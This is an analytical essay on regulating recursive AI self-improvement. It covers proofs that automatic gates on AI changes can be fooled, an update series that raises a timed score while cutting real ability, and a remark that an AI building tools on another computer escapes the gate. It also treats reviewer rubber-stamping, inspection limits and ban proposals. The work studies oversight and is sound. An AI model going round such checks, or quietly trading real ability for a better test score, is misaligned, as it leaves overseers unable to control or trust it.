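No automatic gate can accept every program that improves on its predecessor and reject every program that doesn't. Suppose *p* always fails at its one task. Let *q* be a program that runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*) and then does the task only if the gate has rejected it. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* fails, and the gate has accepted something no better than *p*. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* succeeds, and the gate has missed an improvement. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

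Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to find, but the program still exists. Giving the gate the easier task of picking one improvement from any list of proposals that contains one doesn't help either.

Checking works again if the designers limit the time each program has to finish its task, the number of proposals considered, and the time for generating each one. The gate can then run everything and compare the scores. The trick with *q* fails because *q* has to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time allowed, so *q* scores zero.

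But the gate now guarantees improvement only on the timed test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise an agent's timed score while reducing what it can actually do. The agent starts out able to do ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After one update the scores are 1 and 9, and after five they are both 5. The gate has accepted every update correctly by its own standard, and the agent has lost half its abilities without trying to deceive anyone. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

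Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks about safety over a long series of changes. At step *n*, let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the "true positive rate") the chance that it accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

The chances of accepting unsafe changes must add up to a finite total, however long the process continues, while the total for safe changes must grow without limit. A total ban is a gate that rejects every change, so both totals are zero, which meets the first condition but fails the second.

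Many gates that do accept changes fail as well. A classifier gate judges a change by its features, so if safe and unsafe changes can look alike, making the gate stricter about unsafe changes also makes it reject more safe ones. Scrivens proves that if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* greater than 1, the total for safe changes must be finite too. Some slower schedules escape this result, but classifiers still do badly over long periods. In one example where the δₙ add up to 1 over a million steps, the best possible classifier reaches a total of about 87 for safe changes, while a gate that requires proof of safety reaches about 500,000.

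Scrivens's example of such a proof starts from a version of the system that people have already verified. The gate accepts only changes small enough that they provably can't use up the system's safety margin. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance were safe, although "safe" meant only that the model's error at predicting text stayed below a fixed threshold, and the permitted distance rested on an estimate. For a model with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter one, Scrivens calculates that about two training steps would fit within the limit. Meeting the second condition also wouldn't guarantee the improvement people want, because a system could make endless safe changes within the permitted distance and never become much better than when it started.

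### What the theorems leave to testing

Neither paper shows that testing an AI's changes is useless in practice. Moser and colleagues prove that every fully general gate fails on some program, but they don't show whether a developer will ever encounter that program or how often ordinary tests fail. Answering those questions takes experiments, such as mixing known bad changes in with good ones and counting how many get through. Their theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though they don't show that the person would judge correctly.

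The impossibility result matters less to someone who already wanted a ban. It rules out combining soundness (accepting only improvements) with completeness (accepting all of them), and a supporter of a ban would be willing to give up completeness. A gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof that it is an improvement is sound, but it rejects infinitely many improvements that can't be proved. It is still more permissive than a ban, which rejects every change. In practice, nobody knows how to write such proofs for most changes to a large neural network.

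Scrivens likewise lists cases that the classifier result doesn't cover, such as changes drawn from a set that people have already checked, or safe and unsafe changes that are easy to tell apart. A classifier may also be good enough for a short series of perhaps 100 changes. A company that screens ten new models a year would take a decade to reach 100, while an agent that edits its own tools every five minutes would get there in a working day.

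Both papers assume that the gate checks every change, but an AI that builds itself a calculator on somebody else's computer submits nothing for it to check.

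## The view that the law should forbid it to developers

A legal ban would apply to the companies that build AI, so it wouldn't depend on the AI's obedience. It could also forbid a company to let its model develop a successor, which a lock on the model's own code wouldn't prevent, since the old model's weights need not change in the process. The law would do little about an AI that had already escaped its developer's control, so supporters want it in force before that could happen.

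### How much of the work AI already does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

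The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude judged how automated it was. A company's own model is not an ideal judge, so the 26% figure could be fairly inaccurate.

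METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the effect on progress, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers, one of its measures fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

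If both central guesses are right, Anthropic without AI's help would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate, and would need about 20 months to make the progress it now makes in a year. That is roughly how much a fully effective ban would have slowed progress in late 2026. A ban would slow progress more if AI's contribution kept growing, as people worried about recursive self-improvement expect.

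### Three proposed bans

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, proposed a limit on self-improvement in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two American proposals followed in September 2026. Representative Ro Khanna announced a Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

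| | What it forbids | What lifts the ban | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red line | An AI copying or improving itself, or creating new AI of similar or greater ability | Explicit human approval and assistance | Scientists' statement of March 2024, binding on nobody |
| Khanna's bill | Recursively self-improving models, and models that alter their own main goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement | Federal safeguards, plus an agency's approval of the activity | Announced in September 2026; not law |
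| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait; it also pauses other advanced AI | Nothing, for superintelligence; for the pause, a new agency with rules and a review process | Introduced in September 2026; not law |

Under the red line, no AI system "should be able to" improve itself without people. Read literally, this means a developer would break the rule by building an AI that could improve itself alone, even if it never did. IDAIS also wants developers to be required to show that their systems won't cross the line, and wants governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

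The summary of his bill that Khanna gave to CNBC leaves open how the law would define recursive self-improvement. Under Anthropic's strict definition, which requires full autonomy, the law would allow everything Anthropic reports doing now, but a definition that covered any feedback loop could forbid much of it. The other provisions are clearer. A federal agency would license the training and deployment of models, independent auditors would work inside every frontier company, and employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties.

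Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI that reaches a certain level of capability, whatever method produced it. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might attract some Republicans.

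The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an international appeal launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It mentions unauthorised self-improvement only as an example and endorses no specific line. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

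### Does a rubber stamp count?

The IDAIS red line allows self-improvement that people approve and assist. One objection, from an online discussion of such a red line, is that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models. If the line forbids only fully autonomous improvement, a company can comply by having somebody approve whatever the AI proposes, which may hardly slow the company down. If the line is stricter, regulators need a way to measure how autonomous a company's research is. Even a well-defined threshold might only delay the outcome people fear.

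Conitzer encountered the same problem in October 2026 at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Conitzer's working group had to list conditions under which proceeding with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

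The group soon realised it needed a clearer definition. If the definition includes cases where people still do some steps while AI greatly speeds up the rest, the process already exists. If AI does everything except obtain hardware and get its proposals approved, the people approving them may stop understanding what they approve. Conitzer compares these people to a judge deciding on bail who sees only that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Judges already tend to defer to such programs, and an AI arguing for the safety of an even more capable AI would be harder to contradict.

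The volume of work makes this worse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automatic system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. If the law required a person to approve every decision, and each approval took ten seconds, Anthropic would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers.

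So the law would have to require approval for only a few important decisions, such as starting a large training run. It could also require that reviewers be tested as developers can test an automatic gate, by mixing known bad changes in with good ones. A reviewer who approves most of the bad changes is not providing a real check. Such tests would catch careless approval, but only for faults that the testers already know how to recognise.

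### Forbidding a capability instead

These difficulties make a limit on capability more attractive. An AI that is dangerous because of what it can do is just as dangerous if people designed every part of it. Regulators could test the AI itself without working out who did which research. The same online discussion includes a proposal to set the limit using a benchmark of long real-world tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project.

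The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard it is to write such a limit. Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that it would outlaw AI already in use. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

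This criticism seems right about the text. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also lists the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. Most coding agents arguably have that capacity, since they can edit their own notes and tools. The sponsors might accept this result, because they want to pause advanced AI anyway and their summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But the skills needed to speed up AI research are largely those of a good programmer, so a developer probably couldn't remove them without making the model much worse at ordinary software work.

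A narrower definition would still need a reliable test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and that kind of uncertainty would make a threshold in criminal law hard to apply.

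### Could anyone check?

METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress is probably the closest thing so far to an inspection under such a law. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Everyone else therefore has to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would be less willing to rely on somebody else's inspectors. The redactions don't show that inspectors would miss a violation, because METR had already seen the evidence. But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, which a company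 breaking the law would have no reason to do.

A large training run is much easier to observe than the research that precedes it. The run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which is why IDAIS proposes registering such runs. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. The research consists of ideas, code and smaller experiments, and can look like any other software work. Even Anthropic had to go through its own messages and work records to estimate Claude's share of it.

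That is especially a problem for a ban on the method. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a company had trained no large model since March, but not that people, rather than an AI, had thought of the improvements in its next one. If Conitzer is right that a few key algorithmic improvements might let an AI train a model more powerful than itself, those are the improvements inspectors most need to find.

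The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a technical body for AI similar to the one that carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The precedent is encouraging for chips, which inspectors can count, but less so for research. A treaty that countries could verify would therefore probably limit chips and training runs, which would slow self-improvement without directly forbidding it.

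### Costs, and milder laws

A strict ban would also stop useful work, such as the Claude agents' research on supervising stronger models. Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but a company could describe much of its other work as safety research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

Companies or countries could instead agree on a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for this, and Anthropic expects its figures for automated research to change if it happens. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Another option is licensing, which Khanna's bill includes. A regulator could, for example, let a company automate its testing but require people to design the next model. This would preserve more of the benefits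 than a ban would, but the regulator would need a list of conditions, and Conitzer's working group found it very hard to produce one.

The most common objection to any national limit is that rivals would continue. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That week, President Donald Trump said of the competition that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence abroad, but its own prohibitions would not depend on those agreements.

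### When is it a Prisoner's Dilemma?

People often describe this competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests the description with a simple game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1. It also causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. If the damage from two projects adds up, each player's payoffs are:

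| | The other starts | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| **You don't** | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does, so a player gains by starting if *r* is less than 1. But if both players start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative when *r* is more than ½. If neither starts, each gets 0. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between ½ and 1. At *r* = ¾, for example, both players start and each gets −½ instead of 0. At *r* = ¼, both start and gain, so a ban would hurt them. At *r* = 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a player with no rival, and a country that believed this would have reason to ban it even if no other country did.

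Conitzer assumes that one player's project affects the other only through the damage. Trump's remark suggests that losing the race would also be bad in itself. Suppose each player loses an extra half a unit when the other starts a project. Each player's choice stays the same, because this loss depends only on what the other player does. But the payoff when both start falls to ½ − 2*r*, so the Prisoner's Dilemma now begins at *r* = ¼. Treating AI as a race therefore makes a mutual ban more valuable but leaves each side just as tempted to break it.

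The game changes if a second project adds no further risk, perhaps because recursive self-improvement either always leads to catastrophe or never does. With Conitzer's original benefits, a player who starts then gets 1 − *r* whatever the other does. A player who holds back gets −*r* if the other starts and 0 if neither does. When *r* is less than 1, both players start and are better off than if neither had. When *r* is more than 1, each wants to do whatever the other does. At *r* = 3/2, for example, holding back is best if the other player holds back, but if the other starts, starting too gives −½ instead of −3/2.

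Conitzer imagines two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. The tenants could get into this situation by habit, if they had always lit tiny candles safely and then the shops had only large ones. AI companies may likewise be continuing a race that began when their systems were much less dangerous.

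In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, because each side gains by cheating even when it is certain that the other is complying. But in the candle game, good verification might be enough, because neither side wants to start if it is confident that the other won't. Conitzer thinks the actual damage probably lies between the two extremes.

Real governments may also disagree about *r*. Suppose the damage is the same whether one government starts or both do, and one government believes *r* is ¼ while the other believes it is 3/2. The first will start regardless. The second thinks starting is a terrible idea, but it expects to suffer the damage anyway, so it starts too. Better verification wouldn't help, because the first government isn't hiding anything. It would hold back only if it changed its mind about the risk or faced a penalty of more than ¾, which is what it expects to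 gain by starting.
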